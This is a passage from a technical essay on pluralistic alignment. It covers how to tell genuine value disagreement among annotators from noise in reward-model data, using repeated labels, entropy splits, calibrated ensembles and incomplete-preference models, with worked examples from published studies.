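P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s is supposed to indicate an answer that divides people. But when the two means are equal, the formula gives 50 percent whatever the standard deviations are. Labels on that pair alone therefore still cannot distinguish two opposed camps from indifference.

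Zhang and colleagues distinguished indifference from division by also using ties and the strength of each preference. They model the difference between the two rewards as normally distributed. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. If annotators are mostly indifferent, with an average difference of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79 percent will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If they are divided, with the same average but a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that only 20 percent will call it a tie and 45 percent will significantly prefer one answer or the other.

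| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' normal distributions | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' five-score model | – | 0.648 |

The five-score model predicts how likely annotators are to give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The distributional models detect some disagreement that ordinary scores miss, and the better ones do so without losing much accuracy in predicting which answer people prefer. At 0.648, however, the model still gives the stronger warning to the wrong pair about 35 times in 100. The target also includes every kind of annotator disagreement, so even a perfect model would flag pairs with confusing wording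 as well as pairs that involve a moral conflict.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated labels from the same person show how consistently they take one side of a disagreement. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

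Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Misclicks cannot explain much of this inconsistency, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2 percent of trials.

Choices on one controversial pair were split 53 to 47. If everyone had chosen at random with those odds, a participant's more common answer would have made up about 60 percent of their answers. The actual figure was 86 percent, so most participants consistently favored one option.

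We can also estimate how much of the split came from inconsistency within people and how much from stable differences between them. A choice that goes to A with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance on this pair was about 0.25. The mean and spread of participants' consistency imply that the variance within one person's answers averaged about 0.10. Inconsistency therefore accounted for about 40 percent of the variance, and stable differences for about 60 percent. On the other two controversial pairs, stable differences accounted for roughly 55 percent.

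*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs of patients 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when some details favored one patient and some favored the other.

People seem to judge AI assistants' answers less consistently than they judge kidney patients, although the evidence is thin. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. This was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

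Suppose each person has a usual choice on every pair and makes it with the same probability on both occasions. If we ignore ties, a 68 percent match implies a probability of 80 percent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four equally consistent annotators with identical preferences would all give the same label on only 41 percent of pairs, so inconsistency alone could cause dissent on the other 59 percent. That is more than the 39 percent that Zhang and colleagues counted in MultiPref. The 39 percent therefore cannot serve as an estimate of value plurality, although ten people are too few to conclude that inconsistency alone caused the dissent, and Zhang and colleagues' definition left out the mildest disagreements.

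Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57 percent of these as non-attitudes, ratings from people who have no opinion to report. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100.

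Another 32 percent were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One person rated a neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" once at 87 and once at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. They attributed most of the remaining cases to confusion about the task. The percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show how common stable preferences are. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether a text gives people anything to have a preference about.

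A developer who removed inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, would get cleaner labels but also a stricter assistant. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

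Annotators can also agree more when they score the same texts a second time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored 250 of them. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. They had initially disagreed strongly on some of the 250 texts, so part of the convergence was to be expected, since unusually large errors rarely happen twice. Without the second round, all of the initial disagreement could have been mistaken for a difference in judgment.

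### Splitting a prediction's entropy

Few developers have repeated labels, so many try to separate the sources of uncertainty using the ensemble alone. *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual method. The total uncertainty about a comparison is the entropy of the members' average prediction, which has two parts. One is due to disagreement between members and equals the information gain that Zhou and Biyik used to choose comparisons. The other is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions.

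Two ensembles with two members each show how the split works:

| Members' predictions that A will win | Total | Member disagreement | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits |

Both ensembles predict a 50 percent chance on average, so the total entropy is 1 bit in each case. In the first, every member predicts a 50 percent chance. In the second, each member's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but the members predict opposite outcomes. Engineers call the part of the total that comes from disagreement between members epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. They call the rest aleatoric uncertainty and attribute it to randomness in the data.

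Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the split on photographs of faces, each labeled for emotion by at least ten people, using dropout to produce the members. The remainder had a correlation of 0.30 with annotator disagreement, while member disagreement had almost none (−0.03). The images that members disagreed about most included dark-skinned faces and a face turned away from the camera, even where annotators were almost unanimous. The researchers blamed the pretraining photographs, which mostly showed white celebrities. The remainder was largest for faces with ambiguous expressions, but also for drawings and for faces partly hidden by hands.

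*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing*, the later study of facial expressions, found a much stronger link between member disagreement and annotator disagreement. This may be partly because it trained on only one label per face, so members can easily end up on opposite sides of a near-tie.

The split therefore removes much of the estimation noise, but the remainder still lumps together very different groups of people. Suppose every member correctly predicts that 50 percent of labels will favour A:

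| Annotators | Remainder | Variance between people | Variance within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 1 bit | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Everyone chooses A half the time | 1 bit | 0 | 0.25 |

The first group has two firm camps, while the members of the last group don't differ from one another. The remainder is 1 bit for all three groups because it depends only on the pooled share of labels. *RewardUQ* states the underlying assumption that the Bradley–Terry model treats all variation in the labels as random noise. The model has no term for who did the labelling.

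In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) state that aleatoric uncertainty covers both differences between people and changes in one person's mood and context. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores, and an ensemble of three such models measures epistemic uncertainty. They recommend discarding or penalising scores with high uncertainty of either kind, and report that assistants trained on the more certain scores improved more. This is a reasonable precaution against bad scores, but if aleatoric uncertainty is high because people firmly disagree, the rule removes the comparison from training, and the assistant learns nothing about how to handle the disagreement.

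### Two models for each person

Dividing the remainder requires knowing who gave each label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) kept this information by giving a language model a separate output head for each annotator, on top of shared layers. It used 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators checked for hate speech, and a second dataset that 82 annotators labelled for emotions. On seven yes-or-no tasks, a majority vote of the heads did at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. On all seven, disagreement between the heads also matched disagreement between annotators better than standard uncertainty estimates did.

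These heads were trained on labels from different people, unlike those of Banerjee and colleagues, which were all trained on the same labels. But each head is also an estimate based on a limited number of labels, some of which the annotator might not repeat, so two people with identical preferences could end up with heads that disagree.

A developer can measure this noise by training two models for each person, on disjoint halves of that person's labels. Take two new answers, A and B, and let m₁ and m₂ be the margins that person i's two models give them:

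m₁ = μ + v + e₁

m₂ = μ + v + e₂

Here μ is the average margin across all people, and v is the stable difference between person i and that average. The errors e₁ and e₂ come from the particular labels in each half and from randomness in training. If the errors are independent of each other and of v, they add nothing to the covariance between m₁ and m₂ across people, just as independent anchor errors did in Afrin and Shihab's method. The covariance then equals the variance of v, the variation due to stable differences between people.

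For example, suppose the margins have a variance of 1.0 across people, and the covariance between the two halves is 0.3. Stable differences then account for 0.3 of the variance and noise for 0.7. If the margins are normally distributed, this changes how large the minority on each pair appears to be:

| Average margin in favour of A | Models that favour B | People whose stable margin favours B |
|---|---|---|
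| 1.0 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 36% |

Most of the apparent minority on the first pair is noise, so a developer who counted the models would overestimate the minority about fivefold. The second pair has a real division, and the same count would overestimate the minority only slightly.

Collecting more labels per person increases the stable share of the variance, but slowly. Averaging a person's two models halves the noise to 0.35, which raises the stable share from 30 to 46 percent. If noise falls in proportion to the number of labels, reaching 80 percent would take more than nine times the number of labels in one half.

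The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of annotators. With 18 annotators, the standard error of the covariance on a single pair is about 0.25, so an estimate of 0.3 could easily arise if the true value were zero. With 1,000, the standard error is about 0.03. A developer with fewer annotators could average the covariance over many pairs, but would then learn only how much people differ in general, not which comparisons divide them.

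Existing datasets would give each model little training data. Annotators labelled about 225 pairs each on average for MultiPref and about 75 for HelpSteer2, so half of one person's labels would be roughly 110 comparisons in MultiPref or 40 in HelpSteer2. That is too few to train a large reward model from scratch, but it may be enough for a simple one. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to the 60 choices each participant made in each session, using eight details about the patients.

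The errors in the two halves also have to be independent. If both models share layers that the developer fine-tuned on all of the person's labels, as in Davani and colleagues' design, each half of the labels influences the model trained on the other half, and the resulting shared errors would look like stable preferences. The same thing happens if one annotator labelled mostly programming questions and another mostly stories, because both of the first annotator's models will extrapolate to stories in a similar way, whatever that person thinks of stories. To avoid this, the developer should give everyone the same mixture of prompts and train the shared layers on other people's labels.

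The developer also has to decide what counts as stable over time. If both halves come from the same afternoon, a passing mood affects both models and adds to the covariance. Putting different sessions in different halves prevents this, but it also treats a considered change of mind as noise.

Keswani and colleagues measured how often each participant's session models agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Some participants came to rely on fewer details about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been tired or worked out what mattered to them, and that the choices alone do not show which.

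When there are too few labels per person, a developer can compare groups instead. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a Bayesian model that estimates how competent each annotator is and where groups of annotators consistently give different labels. This could reveal the disagreement between the two communities in the earlier example even if each member had labelled only a few pairs. But the developer must choose the groups, and the model would miss stable differences within a group whose members are evenly split.

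### Persistent biases and plurality within one person

The covariance measures whatever persists in a person's labels, and this need not be a value. An annotator who always mistakes length for thoroughness has a stable bias that looks the same in the data as a considered preference for detail. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who understand "helpful" differently. One looks for information and another for emotional support, and both label consistently. The two might still agree completely about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same question works differently across groups.

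A developer could also point out factual errors in the answers, explain the criteria and collect the labels again. If the covariance falls sharply, much of the apparent difference in values came from misinformation or misunderstanding. Any difference that remains is better evidence of value plurality, which by definition persists under full information. It still wouldn't show that every remaining ranking is permissible, because people can hold a bad view consistently.

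The opposite mistake is to dismiss all inconsistency as noise. Someone who finds two rankings equally permissible may rank A above B on Monday and B above A on Thursday, and this adds to the error estimate in the split-half design. This could explain the varying ratings of the reply about Kanye West. Boerstler and colleagues found that participants almost never changed their answers on easy pairs and changed them more often on pairs they found difficult, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all inconsistency. But someone with a definite, weak preference would also change their answers more often, so this pattern doesn't prove incommensurability.

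Other cases of incommensurability do not show up in the labels. Suppose an annotator finds the candid and the kind feedback on the short story incommensurable. If the form requires a choice, this annotator might always pick the candid answer out of habit. Both halves of the labels then support the same ranking, and they look the same as labels from someone who firmly prefers candour.

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators whether the options are incommensurable, but Wang doubts that enough of them could answer reliably. A small group of experts might be able to, but Wang objects that they would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy.

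Annotators could take the small-improvement test without learning the concept behind it. When someone marks two answers as a tie, the form could show the pair again with a small, noticeable improvement to one answer. This would identify the annotators who were indifferent, but it would not separate those who find the answers incommensurable from those who are unsure which is better.

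## Training ensembles to represent different values

When 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, nearly every member of an ensemble trained on many pooled labels will rank A first. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) changes the training target so that the ensemble preserves the split. Members with 60 percent of the ensemble's total weight should rank A first, and members with the other 40 percent should rank B first. Such an ensemble contains conflicting rankings by design, but those rankings need not match any real person's.

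### Pairwise calibration

Each member has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a prompt and two answers, let v be the total weight of the members that score A above B, and let p be the share of people who prefer A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (v − p)² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers that the original assistant might write. If ε is zero, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated.

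Suppose an ensemble has five equally weighted members, and 60% of the human votes on a pair favor A. The error is zero if three members rank A first, 0.04 if four do, and 0.16 if all five do. Only the members' rankings affect this error, so a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.405, which correctly predicts the 60/40 split, still counts as a full vote for A when used as a member. The training data must include the vote share for each pair, but need not identify who cast each vote.

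Even when an ensemble's rankings are calibrated, users may not see answers in the same proportions as the rankings. Suppose a developer trains one assistant on each member and picks an assistant at random for every request. If a member scores A above B by 1 point, and its assistant was equally likely to write either answer before training, the trained assistant writes A rather than B with probability σ(1/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. At λ = 1, this is 73 percent. If members with 70 percent of the ensemble's weight favour A by 1 point and the rest favour B by 1 point, users who see one of the two answers get A only 59 percent of the time. At λ = 0.2, they get it 70 percent of the time, as intended. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this gap and define calibration by rankings mainly because this is easier to analyse.

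### How many members it takes

Perfect calibration is always possible in principle, because a developer could give each annotator their own ensemble member. Far fewer members are enough for one prompt and a fixed list of answers. For example, we can write each annotator's ranking of ten answers as a list of 45 zeros and ones, one for each pair of answers, and the vote shares are the average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of at most 46 of the lists gives the same vote shares, so the ensemble needs at most 46 weighted members.

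Finding the right rankings is much harder than knowing they exist. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find them in polynomial time, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares. The difficulty is that some combinations of vote shares are impossible. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so the three shares cannot add up to more than 200 percent, which rules out 70 percent for each. A fast method for finding calibrated ensembles would also reveal which combinations are possible for any number of answers. That would solve the classic hard problem of ordering items to violate as few "this before that" requirements as possible.

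Approximate calibration needs surprisingly few members. Draw k people at random and turn each person's ranking into a member with weight 1/k. On a pair where a share p prefers A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). At least one possible draw must do as well as the average, so an ensemble of about 1/(4ε) members with error ε or less always exists:

| Members | Guaranteed limit on average squared error | Equivalent gap between votes and people |
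|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 25 points |
| 8 | 0.031 | 18 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

The limit doesn't depend on how many people or prompts there are. But the proof uses the complete rankings of real people, which the developer doesn't have.

Small ensembles can also omit minority preferences with little loss of calibration. If 10 percent of people prefer B, eight people drawn at random will all prefer A 43 percent of the time. The unanimity rule would then rank A above B, although the squared error on the pair is only 0.01.

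### Removing outlier members

A well-calibrated ensemble could still include a member that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues give each member a disagreement score, the probability that it ranks a random pair differently from a random person. A member is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score, plus an allowance of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that for any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. A developer can use the members' votes, without further human labels, to remove all outliers and keep the calibration error below (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

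Suppose an ensemble is perfectly calibrated, β is 5, and the same 10 percent of people disagree with the majority on every pair. A member that matches the majority scores 10 percent, the lowest achievable score, so the threshold is five times that, or 50 percent. A member that represents the minority scores 90 percent, and the developer removes it. The remaining members agree with each other on every pair, even though one person in ten disagrees with them every time, and the calibration error has risen to only 0.01.

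The disagreement score measures how unpopular a ranking is, not whether it is permissible, so a carefully reasoned minority view can fail this test while a common prejudice passes. Wang's proposal needs somebody to exclude the absurd weightings, which this procedure does not do.

The theorem also provides very little information where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, annotators sided with the majority only 63 percent of the time on average, so every possible member has a disagreement score of at least 37 percent. With β at 3, the threshold is above 100 percent, so no member can count as an outlier.

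### Training one member at a time

To build an ensemble in practice, Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic that adds members in stages:

1. Train a reward model to predict the vote shares.
2. On each pair, subtract the ensemble's vote from the share of people, which leaves a remainder.
3. Train another reward model so that σ(margin) comes as close as possible to the remainder.
4. Add it to the ensemble and reset all the weights to minimise the squared error.
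5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble has enough members or the error on held-out data stops falling.

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B and the first member ranks A first. The ensemble's vote for A is then 1, which leaves a remainder of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Since σ(margin) can't be negative, the second member fits this remainder best by scoring B far above A. Weighting the first member by 0.7 and the second by 0.3 then reproduces the split.

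The published formula gives a different result if the dataset lists B first. The share of people for B is then 0.3 and the ensemble's vote for B is 0, so the remainder is +0.3. The second member now fits best by giving B a 30 percent chance, so it also ranks A first and the ensemble stays unanimous. The views in the ensemble therefore depend partly on the order in which the dataset lists the answers. In both cases, the second member corrects the first one's errors, and its rankings need not match those of any group of people.

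### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight members, all starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with several votes per pair. The votes came from people in every dataset except PersonalLLM, by far the largest, which used votes from ten reward models. An ensemble trained on PersonalLLM was therefore learning to reproduce the disagreements of another ensemble.

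The best possible single model would always pick the majority's answer. On held-out prompts, an ensemble needed only two to four members to beat this hypothetical model on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at about six members.

This benchmark is less demanding than it sounds. If a share s of people are on the majority side of a pair, the best single model has an error of (1 − s)². Two members that always rank answers in opposite orders split every vote 50/50, which gives an error of (s − 0.5)². The difference works out at 0.75 − s. Two members that have learned nothing at all therefore beat the best single model whenever the average majority is below 75 percent:

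| Dataset | Votes per pair | Average majority | Advantage of a constant 50/50 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

The MultiPref result is therefore weak evidence that the members learned anything about what divides people. The Reddit result is better evidence, because members that disagreed indiscriminately would clearly have lost. Comparing the ensemble with a single model that predicts vote shares as probabilities would be more informative, since such a model could output a 60/40 split without a second member.

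The size of the errors is also hard to interpret. With four annotators, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has an expected measured error of 0.06 on a 60/40 pair (0.6 × 0.4 / 4), because four votes are a noisy estimate of what the population prefers. Halpern and colleagues prove that low error on enough data carries over to new pairs, but the guarantee is very loose. For eight linear heads on a representation of 4,096 numbers, it requires about 1.5 billion comparisons to ensure that the measured error is within 0.25 of its expected value.

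To see whether the members differed, the researchers had them rank 100 generated answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, with the Reddit members most alike. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that members that differ only in their seeds can also rank different answers first, so distinct rankings need not reflect distinct values.

The published examples seem to differ more in style than in values. The first five members all chose cautious, neutral answers when asked whether the Bible is based on facts, but one answer was a single sentence and others gave more background. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that length and format are among the main causes of disagreement in such data.

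### What vote shares leave open

A perfectly calibrated ensemble is unanimous on a pair only if people agree on it. If everyone prefers A to B but annotators mistakenly choose B 1 percent of the time, an ensemble calibrated to their labels must give 1 percent of its weight to members that rank B first. The unanimity rule then treats the comparison as undecided. If annotators make occasional mistakes on every pair, the rule leaves every pair undecided.

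A developer who knew the error rate could correct for it. If each label is wrong with probability e, the observed share for A is e plus (1 − 2e) times the true share, so with e at 10 percent, an observed 90 percent means everyone prefers A. Repeated labels from the same people can help estimate e, but only if people don't repeat their mistakes. Halpern and colleagues' definition doesn't allow for such errors, because it assumes that each annotator has a definite preference on every pair.

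Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest that an assistant with a calibrated ensemble could offer several answers when preferences are "legitimately contested". Vote shares alone cannot identify those cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous labels from a form that forces a choice. They describe the responses to a pair with three numbers:

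- μ is the share of labels for A minus the share for B.
- τ is the variance between people in their own average tendency towards A or B, measured on the same scale from −1 to 1.
- α is the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the form had allowed it.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. α and τ can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². On a 60/40 pair, μ is 0.2, so τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96 and α anywhere from 0 to 0.8, though they can't both be at their maximum. On a 50/50 pair, a perfectly calibrated ensemble's votes split evenly whether people form two groups with firm, opposite preferences, choose at random or cannot compare the answers.

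Having the same people label a pair twice reveals τ, by the same covariance argument as fitting two models to each person. Two labels from different people conflict more often than two labels from one person, by exactly τ/2. Letting annotators abstain reveals α. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to decide whether to treat a disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask the user. Only the combination of ordinary, repeated and abstention-enabled labels identified all three cases reliably. They used 512 ordinary labels per comparison and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. Their formal guarantee requires many more labels. For 95 percent reliability on one comparison like those in the simulation, it would take about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,000 people labelling the pair twice.

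Even then, α does not separate ties from incomparability, and τ includes stable biases as well as stable values.

### Three options and many possible populations

Knowing the exact vote share on every pair does not reveal how people rank three answers. Let A be candid feedback on the weak short story, B a compromise, and C kind feedback. Here are two populations, with each group's ranking written from best to worst:

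| | Half A B C, half C B A | Half B A C, half C A B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Rank A first | 50% | 0% |
| Rank B first | 0% | 50% |
| Rank C first | 50% | 50% |

An ensemble with two members could copy either population and be perfectly calibrated to both. The unanimity rule leaves every pair undecided in both cases, so its results don't depend on which ensemble the training produces, but the members' first choices do. If the developer picks a member at random and shows its top-ranked answer, users will see the compromise half the time with one ensemble and never with the other. Levi's rule permits only answers that some member ranks first, so it would exclude the compromise in one case and the candid answer in the other.

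Halpern and colleagues say that nobody can recover the true distribution of preferences from such data, so they aim for any ensemble that matches the vote shares. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of answers, since ten answers have 45 pairwise vote shares but more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

Asking people to pick the best of three answers would distinguish the two populations in this example. The share of people who rank the answers C, A, B is 0 percent in the first population and 50 percent in the second, and it can be calculated by subtracting the share who rank A first from the share who prefer A to B. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how people's utilities for different answers are correlated, even if the utilities follow a joint normal distribution, and therefore recommends best-of-three questions.

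The same problem arises between prompts. Suppose half the annotators prefer candid feedback on stories and half prefer candid feedback on job applications. The vote shares do not show whether these are the same people. A calibrated ensemble could have one member that favours candour in both cases and one that favours kindness in both, or it could have one that favours candour only for stories and one that favours it only for job applications. If every annotator has the same preference in both cases, the second pair represents none of them. A member of an ensemble may therefore not correspond to any annotator or moral view, even if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated.

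### Several utility functions for one person

Pairwise calibration represents a population as a set of complete rankings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead infers several utility functions for one person, whose values may not rank every pair of options. The person sees a set of options and can keep more than one. Rejecting an option means that another in the set is better, and keeping two means that neither is better than the other.

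For two options x and y, let gᵢ be the amount by which function i scores x above y, and let s be the amount of noise in the person's choices. With d functions, the likelihood is

P(keeps only x) = Φ(g₁/s) × … × Φ(g_d/s)

P(keeps only y) = Φ(−g₁/s) × … × Φ(−g_d/s)

P(keeps both) = 1 − P(keeps only x) − P(keeps only y)

As s approaches zero, every factor becomes 0 or 1 and the model reduces to the unanimity rule. For larger sets, the likelihood also requires that no function rank a rejected option above every option the person kept.

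In the paper's example, the options are points on a line and the person has two hidden utility functions. Three of the options have these scores:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, which scores higher on both functions. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both. The example has no noise, but if s were 1, the person would keep both only 64 percent of the time and would keep 5.2 alone 36 percent of the time, because the two score almost the same on the first function.

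Benavoli and colleagues start with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and update it on 100 such choices among 60 options. The updated process recovers both functions, up to changes of scale that do not affect the rankings.

Each posterior sample in this model is itself a set of functions, which separates two things that an ordinary ensemble mixes together. Suppose we draw four samples of two functions each for two different people, and note which of two answers each function ranks first:

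| Sample | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, A |
| 2 | A, B | B, B |
| 3 | A, B | A, A |
| 4 | A, B | B, B |

If we pooled the eight functions for each person into an ordinary ensemble, both ensembles would split four to four. But every sample for the first person contains a conflict, so the model assigns high confidence to the claim that this person's preferences don't rank the two answers. No sample for the second person contains a conflict, so the model assigns high confidence to the claim that this person prefers one of the answers. Which one is still uncertain, and more data should settle it. The spread between samples represents uncertainty about a person's preferences, while conflict within a sample represents incomplete preferences.

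Conflict within a sample can still come from the person's own ignorance. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023), which introduced the noisy likelihood, gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between two laptops. She may be unable to choose because one is faster and the other lighter, or because she doesn't yet know whether she will use the laptop for simulations or office work. The model represents both situations with several utility functions, but the second isn't value plurality, because telling Alice what her job will involve would resolve the conflict.

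### What fixes the number of functions

The 2025 example assumes two functions. In 2023, Benavoli and colleagues chose the number from the data by adding functions one at a time until the model's predictions of held-out choices stopped improving. They tested this on 50 simulated choices from sets of three, generated by two functions. The predictive score, where higher is better, was −882 with one function, −34 with two, −42 with three and −50 with four, so the method correctly stopped at two. It also found the right number on five engineering datasets, each with three measured outputs serving as the utilities. In one, these were the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts.

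These tests show that the method works when known functions generate the choices. None of them used choices made by people or comparisons of an assistant's answers.

One function does so badly because it cannot explain why somebody keeps two options, so those choices are the evidence for a second function. A form that forces a single choice removes most of this evidence. In 2025, Benavoli and colleagues modelled a rational person with two utilities who, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little each time. The original candid answer scores 8 for candour and 4 for kindness, and the kind answer scores the reverse. If the person's weight on candour averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they pick the candid answer about 69 percent of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility function would take the other 31 percent for mistakes.

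Forced choices can still contain evidence of a second value function. A labeler with two value functions chooses inconsistently when the two qualities conflict, but always chooses an answer that is better on both, however small the difference. Ordinary noise would also cause mistakes when two answers are close on both qualities. A developer would need repeated labels on many kinds of pairs to detect this pattern.

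Cross-validation also selects the number of functions that best predicts a person's choices, which may not be the number of values the person has. If kindness and politeness always rise together in the options, one function is enough to predict choices that depend on both. As with any set under the unanimity rule, the choices cannot show whether the person also holds a view midway between two of the functions.

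### Models for known people and groups

Knowing who gave each label removes much of the ambiguity in the three-option example. A consistent person who prefers A to B and B to C ranks them A, B, C, and a member trained on that person's labels can represent this ranking. But each member's estimates are noisier because it learns from fewer labels.

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) used subjective text-labelling tasks to test ensembles whose members were tied to particular annotators. Tying members to annotators helped on datasets where each annotator had given enough labels to show a stable way of judging. It helped less on a dataset with 670 annotators and uneven coverage, where each member had too little data, and on one with only three annotators, which allowed too few members. Labelling texts differs from scoring an assistant's answers, but reward-model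 training has the same shortage of labels per person.

One way to reduce the noise is to share most of the model between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small number of common reward functions and describes each annotator by non-negative weights on them that add up to 1. With five common functions, only four independent weights need to be estimated for each person. As in Wang's ensemble, the members differ only in their weightings, but here the weightings come from people's choices instead of a judgment about which trade-offs are defensible. The method can misrepresent anyone whose view is not a mixture of the common functions. For example, if all of the functions reward candour, no combination of weights can describe a person who dislikes it.

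Training one member per group gives each member more data, but Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that a person's preferences change with context. A member trained on such a group's pooled labels learns the majority view within it, so the minority's view is lost, like that of the 40 percent who preferred B.

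## Deferring on undecided comparisons

When the members of an ensemble conflict, the assistant can hand the choice to a person. Wang lists this as one of three ways to deal with a choice that an agent has identified as hard. The agent could also pick an option arbitrarily, or change its own objectives until it prefers one. Deferral helps only if the person who receives the question can answer it or has a right to.

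### Turning a conflict into a question

Developers normally use reward models only during training, when the scores help adjust the assistant. A developer who wants conflicts within the ensemble to trigger deferral has to keep using the ensemble when the assistant handles users' requests.

The direct method is to run the ensemble on every request. The assistant drafts several answers, every member scores them, and the assistant sends the draft that all members rank first. If the members rank different drafts first, the assistant asks the user or shows more than one draft. For the weak short story, it could ask whether the writer wants blunt or gentle feedback. With eight drafts and five members, each request requires 40 scores.

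Alternatively, the developer can use the conflicts to teach the assistant when to ask. For each training prompt, the developer adds a clarifying question to the candidate answers and gives it a high reward when the ensemble members conflict and a low reward when they agree. The finished assistant no longer needs the ensemble, but it has to predict from the request alone whether the members would conflict. It also learns the ensemble's false alarms, which the developer can remove only by retraining it.

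Both methods need a rule for which conflicts matter. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often differed on which summary of a post was best. An assistant that asked users about every such case would interrupt them constantly, often over summaries they would find equally good.

### When one answer is right

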